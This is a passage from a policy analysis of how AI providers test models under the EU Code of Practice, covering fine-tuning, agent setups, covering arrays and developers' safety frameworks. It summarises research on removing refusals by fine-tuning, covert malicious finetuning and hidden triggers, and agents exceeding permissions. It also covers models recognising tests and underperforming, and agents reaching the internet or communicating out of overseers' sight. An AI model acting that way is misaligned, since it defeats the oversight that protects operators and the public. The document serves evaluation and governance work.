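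If the 6,000 coding examples averaged 500 tokens each, they came to 3 million tokens. Tuning the model in the earlier calculation on them would take 1.8 × 10^18 operations, about one nine-millionth of the one-third threshold. Compute is a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour has changed, though it may be a reasonable way to decide which companies are big enough to bear a provider's duties.

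Because of these results, a careful provider has known since 2025 that narrow fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour in unrelated areas. It can't predict which customer's data will do this, but it can fine-tune a few copies on typical data before release and measure how their behaviour changes. If it doesn't, it should at least say in its Model Report that it assumes fine-tuned versions will behave like the original.

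### OpenAI's worst-case test

The coding experiment produced bad behaviour as a side effect, but a provider also needs to know what a skilled attacker could achieve on purpose. In August 2025, before OpenAI published the parameters of its two gpt-oss models, Wallace, Watkins, Wang and colleagues (2025) took the attacker's role in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They assumed the attacker had strong technical skills and a large computing budget.

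The researchers trained the larger model to stop refusing requests and to perform as well as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They trained it to use a web browser for biology and to solve hacking challenges in a coding environment for cybersecurity. In both fields it did worse than OpenAI o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below "High" risk under its own safety framework. Compared with other models whose parameters were already public, it may have added slightly to what was available in biology, but it did not advance the frontier much. OpenAI counted these results in favour of release.

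This study is close to what Appendix 3.2 would require of a Signatory that publishes its parameters, because it combines fine-tuning with tools and matches a capable attacker. But OpenAI was judging its own model, and the study did not cover manipulation or loss of control. The result also depends on the training methods available in 2025, and anyone can later apply a better method to the same parameters.

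A Signatory could justify a lighter test for a closed model, because customers can use only the training methods it offers and it can stop a fine-tuning job. Testing the version with the fewest safeguards shows much of what an attacker would gain by removing the model's refusals, but not what further training in hacking would add.

### Can the provider check every job?

A provider that runs a customer's fine-tuning has the customer's data and the finished model on its own servers, so it could test each version before the customer uses it. Microsoft's service does this automatically. A provider can't do the same with a scaffold on the customer's computers. On this view, providers have little need to anticipate how customers will fine-tune, because they can test each version instead.

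The effort needed to check each tuning job depends on the kind of check. Under the Code, 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations in a full assessment, while a tuning job may take an hour. If a provider ran 1,000 jobs a month and one person spent 20 days on each, checking a month's jobs would take about 90 years of work. An automated check is far less demanding. Producing text takes roughly two operations per parameter per token, so a test that generated 2 million tokens with a 100-billion-parameter model would take 4 × 10^17 operations. That is less than 1% of the compute for the 10^8-token job above, and about a fifth of the compute for the job with 6,000 coding examples.

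Providers handle too many fine-tuning jobs to check them by hand. *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026), a post on Microsoft's blog, mentions hundreds of customers for tuned versions of those two models alone. Customers can also fine-tune a model they have already tuned, so a provider may have to check the same model repeatedly.

Privacy is a harder problem, because the insurer's letters may describe its clients' injuries and it will not want the provider's staff to read them. Microsoft runs its evaluations in a private workspace for each customer, does not store the training data for this purpose and keeps only the verdict on whether the model can be deployed. This is a sensible compromise for the insurer, but a provider that keeps only verdicts can't re-examine a borderline case and will struggle to notice when several accounts submit parts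 of the same harmful dataset. When Microsoft fine-tunes an OpenAI model, OpenAI may learn even less, although it has the Article 55 duty for that model.

The checks can also miss important risks. None of Microsoft's four categories is aimed at cyber-attacks or loss of control, two of the risks that every Signatory must assess. Insecure code contains no violence or hate for the checks to detect, and if a model misbehaves only when a trigger appears, a test without that trigger would not reveal the problem. *Covert Malicious Finetuning* (Halawi, Wei, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) showed that training data can teach a model to comply with harmful requests even when each example looks harmless.

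Screening each job is therefore a useful safeguard, but it can't replace an assessment before the provider offers fine-tuning. If the Signatory relies on the screening to keep the risk acceptable, it must also test the screening under Appendix 3.3. The Code doesn't require a provider to screen every job. It could instead restrict fine-tuning to customers it has vetted, or not offer fine-tuning at all.

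### When the parameters are public

A provider that publishes its model's parameters gives up nearly all of these options. Anyone with suitable hardware can tune the model without uploading data to the provider, and the provider will not know how many people have done so. A check by one company then achieves little. Microsoft, for example, offers tuning of gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of OpenAI's two open models, but a customer whose job failed a check there could tune the same model on its own machines.

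| | Closed model with a fine-tuning service | Published parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs the training | The provider or a cloud company | Anyone with the hardware |
| Screening of data and tuned versions | Possible for every job | Only where somebody chooses to do it |
| Training methods available | Those the service offers | Any |
| If tuning proves dangerous | The provider can close the service and withdraw tuned versions | The provider can't recall the copies |

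Measure 5.1 allows for this difference by tying the safeguards to the release strategy. For a closed model, refusals, filters and screening of fine-tuning jobs can support the conclusion that the risk is acceptable. If the model's parameters are public, filters on the provider's servers don't cover copies run elsewhere, and the provider should assume that somebody will train the refusals away. It therefore has to base its conclusion mainly on what the model can do after determined fine-tuning, or on safeguards that survive it.

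The Code also treats publication as irreversible, since it ends a Signatory's duty to protect the parameters from theft once they are public. It suggests holding back the parameters at first as one safety measure, which gives the provider time to study fine-tuning on its own servers. After publication, the provider can still warn users or release a better version, but nobody has to switch.

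## How can a provider choose what to test when the possibilities are unlimited?

Even if nobody fine-tunes a model, customers can set it up in more ways than its provider could ever test. Suppose a provider describes every setup by five features and allows only four settings for each:

| Feature | Setting 1 | Setting 2 | Setting 3 | Setting 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | Simple loop | Planner with helpers | The provider's own coding agent | A popular open-source kit |
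| Tools | File search | Web browser | Terminal | Payment software |
| Permissions | Read only | Approval for every action | Approval for risky actions | No approval |
| Compute budget per agent | 100,000 tokens | 1 million | 10 million | 50 million |
| Number of agents | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |

Five features with four options each make 4^5, or 1,024, combinations, and a sixth such feature would make 4,096. ARC Prize's cheaper maximum-effort run of GPT-6 Astra cost about $17,000. At that price, running one benchmark in all 1,024 setups would cost more than $17 million, and the provider would still have to choose tasks for every other risk.

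The provider therefore needs *reference setups*, a few combinations that represent many others. It can pick the strongest setup, the most widely used ones, the ones its risk scenarios require, or a selection spread evenly across the table.

### The strongest setup as an upper bound

If a model can't complete an attack with an excellent scaffold, every useful tool and a huge budget, it presumably can't do so in a customer's weaker product either:

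ability in an ordinary product ≤ ability in the strongest setup

One expensive test could then replace hundreds of cheaper ones, and the tester would not need to know what any customer had built. This is the best of the four methods for testing capabilities.

Testing only the strongest setup assumes that the tester can tell which setup that is. More tools and more tokens rarely make a model less able, but the best scaffold can differ from model to model. On CORE-Bench, Claude Code helped Opus 4.5 but hindered Opus 4.1. A careful tester would try several strong setups for each risk and take the best score, which can require weeks of engineering and expensive computing. When this approach fails, it is usually because someone later finds a better setup, as the CORE-Bench team did for Opus 4.5.

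The provider also has to describe the test setup when it reports a score. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, argues that a capability claim without this description applies only to the configuration tested.

### Why the bound does not cover behaviour

A strong setup usually has clear instructions, working tools and an engineer who fixes whatever goes wrong. An ordinary product may give an agent vague instructions, an administrator's password and a payment tool that keeps timing out. The agent is less capable in the ordinary product, but it meets more obstacles and can use the password to get around them, so it may overstep its permissions more often.

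*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) expresses this difference in equations, where more ability always improves the chance of doing a task well, but too little or too much of a propensity reduces it. An agent that avoids all risk may never send an urgent payment, while a reckless one may send it to the wrong account. A tester can set the token budget to the maximum and treat smaller budgets as less dangerous, but a propensity has no equivalent maximum to test.

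*Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (Lee, Sriram and Erichson, 2026) tested four OpenAI models on 50 harmful chemistry requests, with and without each of five scientific harnesses. The researchers sent each request three times and counted it if the model complied at least once, as scored by an AI judge. On its own, GPT-5.2 complied with 2% of the plainly worded requests. One harness raised this to 72%, and another left it at 2%. None of the five raised the figure for GPT-6-Luna, a newer model. The researchers don't yet know which parts of the harnesses caused the changes, so a provider could not use these results to predict the effect of an untested harness.

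Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, found that averages can hide differences in how a scaffold affects each model. Across six models, two of three scaffolds changed average safety scores by less than a point. The third split each question among several copies of the model and combined their answers. On a benchmark for *sycophancy*, a tendency to tell users what they want to hear, this third scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

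Some of this may reflect the measurement rather than the models' behaviour, because the splitting removed the multiple-choice options, and changing the question format alone moved most scores by 5 to 20 points. Gringras concludes that every configuration needs its own test. That is reasonable advice for a company with one product, but a model provider can't follow it for all its customers.

*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) argues, more radically, that whether an agent's action is safe depends on how much authority the user granted, and that the text the model receives does not contain that information. If so, a test with one set of permissions reveals little about a product with another. The argument probably goes too far, since a provider can state the limits in the prompt and count how often the model exceeds them.

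The provider should count attempted violations even when they are blocked. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes between what an agent writes, the violations it attempts and the violations that take effect. An attempt blocked by a permission restriction in the test could succeed in a customer's product that lacks that restriction.

Describing a product to the model and asking what it would do would take much less work than running tests, but *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) warns that this assumes a model can predict its own behaviour. According to the paper, good behaviour across different scaffolds will probably remain an open problem for years.

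### The most used setups

A provider could instead rank setups by their share of use and test the top ten. This assumes that most harm occurs where most use occurs. The setups are fairly cheap to build because the provider owns some and can often buy or copy the others. But the ranking requires usage data, which a cloud company may hold or may never collect.

Suppose the ten most-used setups account for 9 million of 10 million monthly tasks, and the model attempts something harmful in one of every million of those tasks, or nine times a month. If the rate in all the other setups is one in 10,000, the remaining million tasks produce 100 harmful attempts. A provider that tested only the top ten would cover 90% of use but miss the setups that produce 92% of the harmful attempts. Ranking setups by use also leaves out new kinds of product, which have no users yet.

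Popular setups are still a good starting point for testing behaviour, especially if the testers also weaken them on purpose. They can remove the approval step, make the instructions vague or break one of the tools, as some customers will do by accident.

### Setups derived from risk scenarios

Another method starts from a harm and works backwards to the setup that would make it possible. If the scenario is criminals using a model to break into a hospital's network, the agent needs a terminal, a network connection, a budget of many millions of tokens and no approval step. The provider can then test that setup, perhaps with a few variants. Signatories have to write scenarios anyway, so most of the extra work is building a realistic imitation of the hospital's network.

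The method depends on the scenario writers having thought of the routes that matter. A scenario about a single agent would not have covered the message board in the Hugging Face incident. The open-ended testing the Code requires may find some routes that nobody wrote down.

Software can also generate test scenarios. *SchemeArena* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2026) contains 400 scenarios that vary agents' goals, pressure and oversight. It includes only scenarios in which at least one model had misbehaved, so its results don't show how often models would misbehave in real use.

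### Every pair of settings in 16 setups

The last method comes from software testing. *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, from the American standards agency NIST, reports that one or two factors caused most of the software failures in the agency's studies, and that progressively fewer failures involved three or more. For example, a program might fail only when the altitude is zero and a volume is below 2.2. A tester can find such faults by trying each pair of settings together at least once, without trying every full combination.

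The five features in the table above form 10 pairs of features, and each pair has 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of settings, which makes 160. A single setup contains 10 of them, one for each pair of features. Covering all 160 therefore takes at least 16 setups, and this grid does it in exactly 16. The three numbers in each cell are the settings for permissions, compute budget and number of agents:

| | File search | Web browser | Terminal | Payment software |
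|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Simple loop** | 1-1-1 | 2-3-4 | 3-4-2 | 4-2-3 |
| **Planner with helpers** | 2-2-2 | 1-4-3 | 4-3-1 | 3-1-4 |
| **Provider's coding agent** | 3-3-3 | 4-1-2 | 1-2-4 | 2-4-1 |
| **Open-source kit** | 4-4-4 | 3-2-1 | 2-1-3 | 1-3-2 |

In the cell for a simple loop with a web browser, 2-3-4 stands for approval for every action, 10 million tokens per agent and 1,000 agents.

The same arithmetic works for triples. There are 10 ways to choose three of the five features, each with 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 triples of settings, or 640 in all. Each setup covers 10 of these, so testing them all takes at least 64 setups. Exactly 64 are enough if they include every combination of settings for the first three features and a suitable fixed rule sets the other two based on those three.

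Software engineers call such a design a *covering array*. The savings can be larger when each feature has fewer settings. Ten yes-or-no features also give 1,024 combinations, and *FairSense* (2025), a method for studying the long-term fairness of machine-learning systems, needs only 12 of them to cover every pair. According to IEEE's *Combinatorial Testing*, finding the smallest array is in general a very hard computing problem, but practical tools come close to the smallest size and can leave out impossible combinations. However, when *SeqTG* (2026) ran two common tools on 100 random examples, about 40% of the tests they generated went to covering the final 10% of pairs.

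### What full coverage does not prove

The grid never tests 1,000 agents with a terminal and no approval step, although this combination resembles the one in the Hugging Face incident. It tests each pair of these settings separately. Only one setup has a terminal and no approval step, and it uses a single agent. The setups with 1,000 agents include a terminal only with read-only permission, and omit approval only with file search. The 16 setups cover only 160 of the 640 possible combinations of three settings. The 64-setup design would include the missing combination, but it covers only a quarter of the possible combinations of four settings.

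Repetition is a bigger problem. A faulty combination in an ordinary program often fails every time, but a model might misbehave in one task out of 1,000. If the testers run 100 tasks in the setup where this happens, their chance of seeing it at least once is:

1 − 0.999^100 ≈ 10%

A 95% chance would require about 3,000 tasks per setup, or 48,000 across all 16. The setups also differ greatly in how many tokens they can use. In the bottom-left cell, 1,000 agents have 50 million tokens each, so one attempt at a task could use 50 billion.

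It is also uncertain whether the rule about one or two factors holds for agents. NIST based it on studies from 1999 to 2004, long before anyone connected language models to terminals, and acknowledges that even broad coverage can't guarantee finding every defect. A covering array also covers only the settings that somebody put in the table. *AgentAssay* (2026), a method for testing agents whose results vary from run to run, multiplies its coverage scores together, so a tester who completely ignores one listed dimension gets a zero, but the score wouldn't reveal a tool that nobody thought to list.

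A covering array is therefore most useful for screening. The provider can run a quick automated test in all 16 setups, then study any that give odd results. Because the provider has only a month or so for a full assessment, it would make sense to use two or three strong setups to bound each dangerous capability, and to test behaviour in popular setups, spoiled versions of them and setups from the risk scenarios.

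### How car suppliers test a part without a car

Car-part suppliers have a similar problem, because they often design a part before they know which vehicle it will go into. ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, calls such a part a *safety element out of context*, and ISO (2012) gave these parts their own clause in the standard's guidance. ZVEI's *Best Practice Guideline*, from the German electrical industry's association, describes how this works for software:

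1. The supplier assumes which safety requirements the part will have to meet and what will surround it in the vehicle.
2. It develops and tests the part on those assumptions and prepares a *safety case*, an argument, with evidence, that the part meets the requirements.
3. It gives the buyer a safety manual that lists the requirements and the *assumptions of use*, which are conditions the buyer has to fulfil.
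4. The buyer checks that the requirements match those of its own vehicle and that the assumptions hold.
5. If they don't, the buyer must add safety measures or choose another part.

ZVEI explains safety analysis with the example of software that locks a car's steering when the car is parked. The lock must never engage while the car is moving, and it depends on a speed reading from another computer in the car. The software could pass every test and still cause a crash if that computer reported a speed of zero on a motorway. A supplier that sold the lock separately would have to state that it assumes a reliable speed reading, and the carmaker would have to make sure the lock received one.

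In *Using Safety Contracts to Guide the Integration of Reusable Safety Elements*, Šljivo, Gallina and colleagues write these statements as contracts, in which the supplier guarantees something about the part if certain assumptions about its surroundings hold. *Strong* contracts apply in every system the part is meant for, and *weak* ones apply only in some. The researchers tried this on software that positions a lifting arm in two construction machines. They stress that safety is a property of the whole system, so a supplier's safety argument may not carry over unchanged to the buyer's machine.

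### An equivalent statement for a model

For a model that is good at programming, a statement of this kind might contain the following, with invented results:

| Part of the statement | Example |
|---|---|
| Setups tested | Three scaffolds with a terminal and a browser, up to 50 million tokens per agent and 10 agents |
| Result for ability | Completed no simulated attack that would take an expert more than 4 hours |
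| Result for behaviour | Exceeded its permissions in 2 of 3,000 tasks when a person approved risky actions |
| Assumptions of use | A person approves payments, and the customer monitors any channel between agents |
| Checks for the customer | Repeat the behaviour test with its own tools and instructions; confirm that software enforces the permissions |
| Changes that require a new assessment | Fine-tuning, more than 10 agents, or removal of the approval step |

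The result for ability is close to a strong contract if the three scaffolds were good enough. The result for behaviour is a weak contract because it applies only to products with the same kind of approval. A customer could read the assumptions much as a factory operator reads the ventilation requirements in a REACH exposure scenario.

The comparison with cars has limits. ZVEI treats a software fault as something that either breaks a safety requirement or doesn't. A model provider can offer only failure rates, and a customer whose tasks differ from those in the test may see a different rate. In the car industry the buyer must carry out checks, but the Code doesn't require a model provider's customers to check anything. The provider also can't use the assumptions to lower its estimate of deliberate misuse, because criminals will ignore them.

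Signatories already state their assumptions about use in the Model Report, but the report goes to the AI Office, and the public gets at most a summary. A provider could turn those passages into a manual for its customers with little extra work.

### What the Code requires for the untested setups

Appendix 3.1 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires model evaluations to have *external validity*. According to the glossary, this means that results must be calibrated well enough to serve as "a proxy for model behaviour outside the evaluation environment". The glossary suggests that a Signatory could show this by documenting the test environment, how varied it is and how it differs from the real world.

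A Signatory might record, for instance, that its imitation hospital had no staff who could notice an attack, or that the agents' tools never failed. This would help the AI Office judge how far to trust a result, but the differences between the test and real use would remain. Testing in varied setups would help more, and would also help with *internal validity*, the accuracy of the result within the test itself. For this, the glossary suggests repeating evaluations in different environments and changing individual parts.

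Measure 4.1 deals with the remaining uncertainty through the safety margin. Besides changes in the sources of risk, the margin must allow for weaknesses in the assessment and for safeguards that stop working. The weaknesses include under-elicitation and the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". Past accuracy suggests a way to estimate the size of the margin for capabilities:

measured ability × margin < start of the next risk tier

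Better testing justifies a smaller margin. Suppose the next tier starts with attacks that would take an expert 20 hours, and the model can complete 4-hour attacks with a budget of 2.5 million tokens. AISI's estimates for the most capable models rose about sevenfold when it raised the budget from that level to 50 million. A margin of seven gives 28 hours, so the provider could not claim that the model is below the tier. If the model still managed only 4-hour attacks with 50 million tokens, and earlier models had at most doubled their results after release, a margin of two would give 8 hours, which is below the 20-hour threshold.

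A multiplier works badly as a safety margin for behaviour. In the chemistry experiment by Lee and colleagues, one harness multiplied GPT-5.2's rate of harmful compliance by 36 and another didn't change it. A margin of 36 would make almost any model look unacceptable, while a margin of two would have been far too small for the worst harness. A provider that can't bound the rate could instead assume that the model will misbehave in some products, and ask whether its own filters and limits on access would contain the harm. It would then have to test those safeguards thoroughly. A provider that has published its model's parameters doesn't have this option.

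## What do developers' frameworks promise, and what do their reports show?

Most large developers publish a *safety framework*, which sets out which abilities the company considers dangerous, how it tests for them and what it will do if it finds them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists full elicitation as a feature these documents share, meaning that developers intend to test in a way that does not underestimate what their models can do. Their promises about testing mostly concern what an attacker could do with the model, and few concern the products that customers build with it.

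### The frameworks in force

OpenAI has two frameworks. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a voluntary policy now in its second version, tracks risks from biological and chemical weapons, cyber-attacks and AI that speeds up AI research. In May 2026, OpenAI added the *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), which explains how the company meets legal requirements, including the EU's Code of Practice. It also covers harmful manipulation and loss of control.

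The two frameworks set very different thresholds for harm. The Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The Frontier Governance Framework includes single incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. If thieves used an agent to steal $5 billion from banks in one attack, the Frontier Governance Framework would cover the theft, but the loss would be far below the Preparedness Framework's threshold.

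The Preparedness Framework may soon change. In August 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that a new version was on the way. No finished replacement is known as of early December.

Anthropic also separates its voluntary policy from its legal compliance. The latest known version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, 2026), in effect since 8 July, sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned AI systems, and automated research, but none for customers who use a model to hack. Anthropic covers that risk in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which it uses to comply with California's law and other regulation.

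*Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026) reports that version 3.1 of Google's Frontier Safety Framework, from April 2026, was still the newest in late September. Microsoft and Amazon first published their frameworks in February 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) lists version 1.1 of Meta's framework, from July 2025, and an xAI framework from August 2025. Both companies may have revised theirs since. Mistral must have a framework because it is a Signatory to the Code, but no public one is known. The Code requires Signatories to publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

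### Promises about the test setup

The current policies of the three largest American developers give quite different amounts of detail:

| Framework | Scaffolds, tools and fine-tuning | Whose abilities matter | When to test or report again |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Best available scaffolds, strongest settings and a version that hardly ever refuses; fine-tuning if OpenAI will publish the parameters | The attacker in OpenAI's own threat model | When a change such as fine-tuning or a major new feature makes the earlier report inapplicable |
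| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | No rule | No rule for testers; the weapons thresholds range from people with basic technical training to well-funded expert teams | Every three to six months, and sooner for a significantly more capable model |
| Google, Frontier Safety Framework | Version 2.0 aimed for scaffolds like those in systems that people were likely to build | For biological and similar weapons, people with low to medium resources | At scheduled assessments, with an early-warning level just below each main threshold |

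OpenAI makes the most specific promise of the three. Its testers try to approximate everything an attacker could get out of the model, and they adjust their methods to the access the attacker would have. The company still treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on the model's capabilities, because someone may later find a better scaffold. It repeats this in the Frontier Governance Framework and says it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out.

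OpenAI also includes tools in the definitions of its highest thresholds. A "tool-augmented" model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. In biology, one way a model can reach Critical is by completing the whole process of making a dangerous agent when connected to laboratory equipment. A tester therefore can't declare a model safe just because it has no tools in ChatGPT.

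Anthropic used to have detailed rules about elicitation. The first version of its policy, from 2023, specified that 1% of compute should go to elicitation and required a sixfold buffer before the next threshold. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced these figures with a general requirement to match the efforts it expected from potential attackers, because it had found that specific methods could quickly become outdated. It removed that requirement too when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Anthropic now promises Risk Reports that describe the evaluations and their results, and says it can't yet specify in advance which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold.

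There is a good case for this flexibility. The CORE-Bench team's detailed scaffold had helped older models but held back Opus 4.5, and a rule that named a scaffold in 2024 could likewise have held back newer models. But outsiders can no longer compare Anthropic's tests with a standard the company set beforehand. The 2024 rule avoided both problems because it named an opponent and left the method open.

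Microsoft's framework comes closest to OpenAI's. It calls for fine-tuning, multi-agent scaffolds and whichever tools maximise the model's performance, with effort scaled to the resources of the attackers in its threat models. Amazon promises to find the limits of its models' dangerous abilities, and to re-evaluate a deployed model before any major update that could meaningfully increase those abilities. Meta starts from a list of catastrophic outcomes and asks whether its model would uniquely enable someone to cause one.

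xAI's framework of August 2025 relied more on the behaviour of the finished system. One of its criteria was that the system should answer fewer than one in 20 requests on restricted subjects. This measures how well the refusals work on the questions in the test. It doesn't show what the model could do for a person who got past the refusals, or for an agent whose instructions looked harmless.

### Attackers and customers

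Under the Code, testers have to match both the attackers in the provider's scenarios and the way the provider expects customers to use the model. OpenAI's and Microsoft's frameworks address the first requirement well, but neither has a clear equivalent of the second.

This may not matter much for abilities, because a test with a strong attacker's setup should also cover customers' weaker setups. But a test with that setup would not show how often a bank's agent, given vague instructions and permission to send payments, makes a payment that nobody authorised.

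OpenAI deals with some of this when it assesses safeguards. It may rely on the claim that the model follows instructions, "even when vague", in a way that rules out severe harm, and a test of that claim could include the bank's vague instructions. It may also claim that the model can't cause harm because the system around it restricts its permissions. OpenAI can guarantee those restrictions in its own products, but not in an agent whose permissions the customer writes. The company prepares its Safeguards Reports for particular deployments, so it would need a different argument for customers who supply their own tools.

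Google's version 2.0, from February 2025, was closer to the Code's second requirement because it referred to systems that people were likely to produce with the model. Version 3.1 defines each of its main thresholds as the minimal set of abilities needed to cause severe harm along a foreseeable path. This also relies on foreseeability but starts from the harm, so a setup on such a path counts even if few customers use it, and a very popular product may not count.

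OpenAI expects monitoring after release and other system-level measures to work better against manipulation than evaluations beforehand, and describes its work on this risk as exploratory. Its tables give three numbered tiers each for cyber offence, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation. This approach is understandable for influence campaigns, which depend on how many accounts an operator runs and whom they reach. It is harder to reconcile with the Code, which requires evaluations for all four mandatory risks, including manipulation. Google has defined a manipulation threshold and tests for it, though it also calls the threshold exploratory.

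### When something changes

Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI repeats its process after "any significant change in the deployment conditions" that makes an existing report no longer reasonably applicable. Its examples are enabling fine-tuning, releasing the parameters and adding significant new features. New agents can also trigger the process, including ones that only OpenAI's staff use.

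The framework is less strict about derived versions. If OpenAI itself fine-tunes a model that was below the High threshold, the new version ordinarily needs no further safety measures unless there is reason to believe its abilities have increased significantly. That is reasonable for a small adjustment to the model's tone, but a rule based on ability could miss other changes in behavior. The experiments with insecure code showed that narrow training can cause such changes without making a model more able.

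Anthropic's triggers also depend mainly on the model. Between its regular Risk Reports, it publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of finding that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. If a customer connected Claude to a factory's machinery, the policy wouldn't require an extra analysis for that reason alone. The next regular report might discuss it, but that could be several months away. OpenAI's triggers wouldn't clearly cover the factory either, because they refer to new or updated deployments and the examples are all changes OpenAI makes.

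METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written for a hypothetical company, calls for a light test before a developer grants a model new tools or uses it to run significant internal operations. If the model's affordances change materially, it calls for a full assessment. No developer has promised to follow this example, but it shows that a framework can make a new tool a trigger for testing.

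Two companies have thresholds that depend on how people use a model. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned systems applies to AI that is "highly relied on" and has extensive access to sensitive assets. A model could therefore cross it without becoming more capable if an organisation gave it more access. Anthropic expects the threshold to apply at first mainly inside large AI companies, and perhaps later in governments. An AI agent at an ordinary bank would probably stay below it, because the threshold concerns sabotage that makes a global catastrophe much more likely.

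One of Google's thresholds applies to a model that people have already used to speed up AI progress substantially. Google can therefore look at what happened instead of guessing how researchers will use the model. But a model crosses the threshold only once it has had this effect, so any advance notice must come from the early-warning level beneath it.

### What system cards disclosed in 2025

Developers report their tests in *system cards*, documents that describe a model's abilities, safety evaluations and safeguards, usually when they release it. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute compared what eight companies had disclosed about elicitation for one model each. Three companies reported methods:

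| Model | Hacking | Biological and similar weapons | AI research and autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Flexible token limits, a code editor, a terminal, and automatic summaries | Five attempts on one virology test, tools, agent harnesses, improved prompts and versions without refusals | Extended reasoning in tests of alignment |
| GPT-5 | 12 attempts and tools | Nothing specific to these tests | Several attempts at software and machine-learning tasks |
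| Gemini 2.5 Pro | A scaffold with tools, and 10 to 50 attempts | Improved prompts | Scaffolds, and 43 runs of 45 minutes or 16 runs of two hours |

For GPT-5, OpenAI also reported custom training, scaffolds and improved prompts, but did not specify which evaluations used them. The institute entered "Not Mentioned" for Meta's Llama 4, xAI's Grok 4 and three Chinese models. A reader could not tell whether those companies used weak setups.

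The two sets of runs that Google disclosed each total about 32 hours, so it compared many short attempts with a few long ones on nearly the same amount of working time. A customer might use a model either way, and the better method depends on the task.

The number of attempts is just as useful to know. A model with a 10% chance of success on each independent attempt has a 41% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts, 72% in 12 and more than 99% in 50. A reader who compared two developers' hacking scores without noticing how many attempts each allowed could easily rank the models in the wrong order.

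None of the methods in the comparison is a named customer product. Many programmers give an agent something like a terminal and a code editor, so the hacking tests for Claude Sonnet 4.5 probably covered a common type of integration. But the comparison does not describe any permissions, approval steps or faulty tools, so readers cannot tell whether the tests resembled a company's working environment or a laboratory with the same software. The most informative disclosures are about strength, which suits a test of ability.

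### Gemini 4 Argon

Google published the much longer *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* alongside the model in October 2026. The commentator thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, counts 217 pages, plus a 14-page model card. The report's contents page lists separate chapters on weapons, hacking, manipulation and loss of control. Manipulation takes up about 15 pages, roughly twice as many as hacking.

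The report has three sections headed "Elicitation", totalling about three pages: one for the assessment as a whole, one for hacking and one for manipulation. Three pages could be enough for a clear table of scaffolds, tools and budgets, but they leave little room to explain why Google chose those setups or how closely they resemble customers' systems. The part on loss of control has a longer section, nearly three pages, on the assessment's key assumptions.

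The results were hard to interpret despite the document's length. thezvi often found scores "where I had no way to tell what they meant". He also criticises Google for comparing Argon with different older Gemini models on different measures, so that Argon always came out ahead. The model card states that the results of *red teaming*, in which people try to make a model misbehave, "satisfied required launch thresholds". A customer can't tell from that sentence which product the red team attacked or how many attempts it made.

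According to thezvi, Argon also recognises much more often than earlier models that it is being tested, though the evidence is mixed on how far this affects the results. This matters for the choice of setup. If a model behaves well because an artificial company network looks like a test, the result will be weak evidence of how it would behave in a real one. Developers could make the difference harder to notice by imitating actual customers' systems. Google at least addresses the subject openly in its chapter on weapons, which has a section on this kind of awareness and on deliberate underperformance.

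### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Cyber

In *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026), OpenAI rated a model Critical for the first time. It concluded that Astra, given "the right tools and access", could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems. OpenAI based this on what the model can do in a suitable setup, without waiting to see whether any customer had built one.

The rating also shows how much a voluntary framework can depend on later decisions. The 2025 Preparedness Framework commits OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards, and says the company expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. OpenAI had still not finished the update by September, as far as is known, so it set out the stronger safeguards for Astra in a post about that model. Outsiders can read those safeguards, but could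 not have used the framework in advance to check whether they were sufficient.

CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* describes how OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber, a model for security work, on real software. They found 81 unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that Firefox's developer classed as highly serious, and developed working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. These results show what the model can do when experts use it. This work was also unusually close to the model's expected use, since OpenAI released it in November to a small group of vetted customers who do authorised security testing. A provider that sells a specialised model to selected customers has a much better idea of what they will build than one that sells a general model to everybody.

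Since the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI has also changed how it tests its own environment. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), teams of its strongest models now try to reach the internet from inside the company's isolated research systems, or to contact agents they are supposed to be separated from. This testing directly addresses the message board that the agents used in July. OpenAI learns more about an environment it controls, but a customer with weaker isolation can't assume that the results apply to its own network.

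The same post describes separate safety reviews before a model moves from research to internal use and from internal use to release. OpenAI relies more on isolation in the first stage and more on the model's alignment and system controls later. This order makes sense because, after release, OpenAI can no longer decide how well outside companies isolate the agents they run.

### What outside evaluators can see

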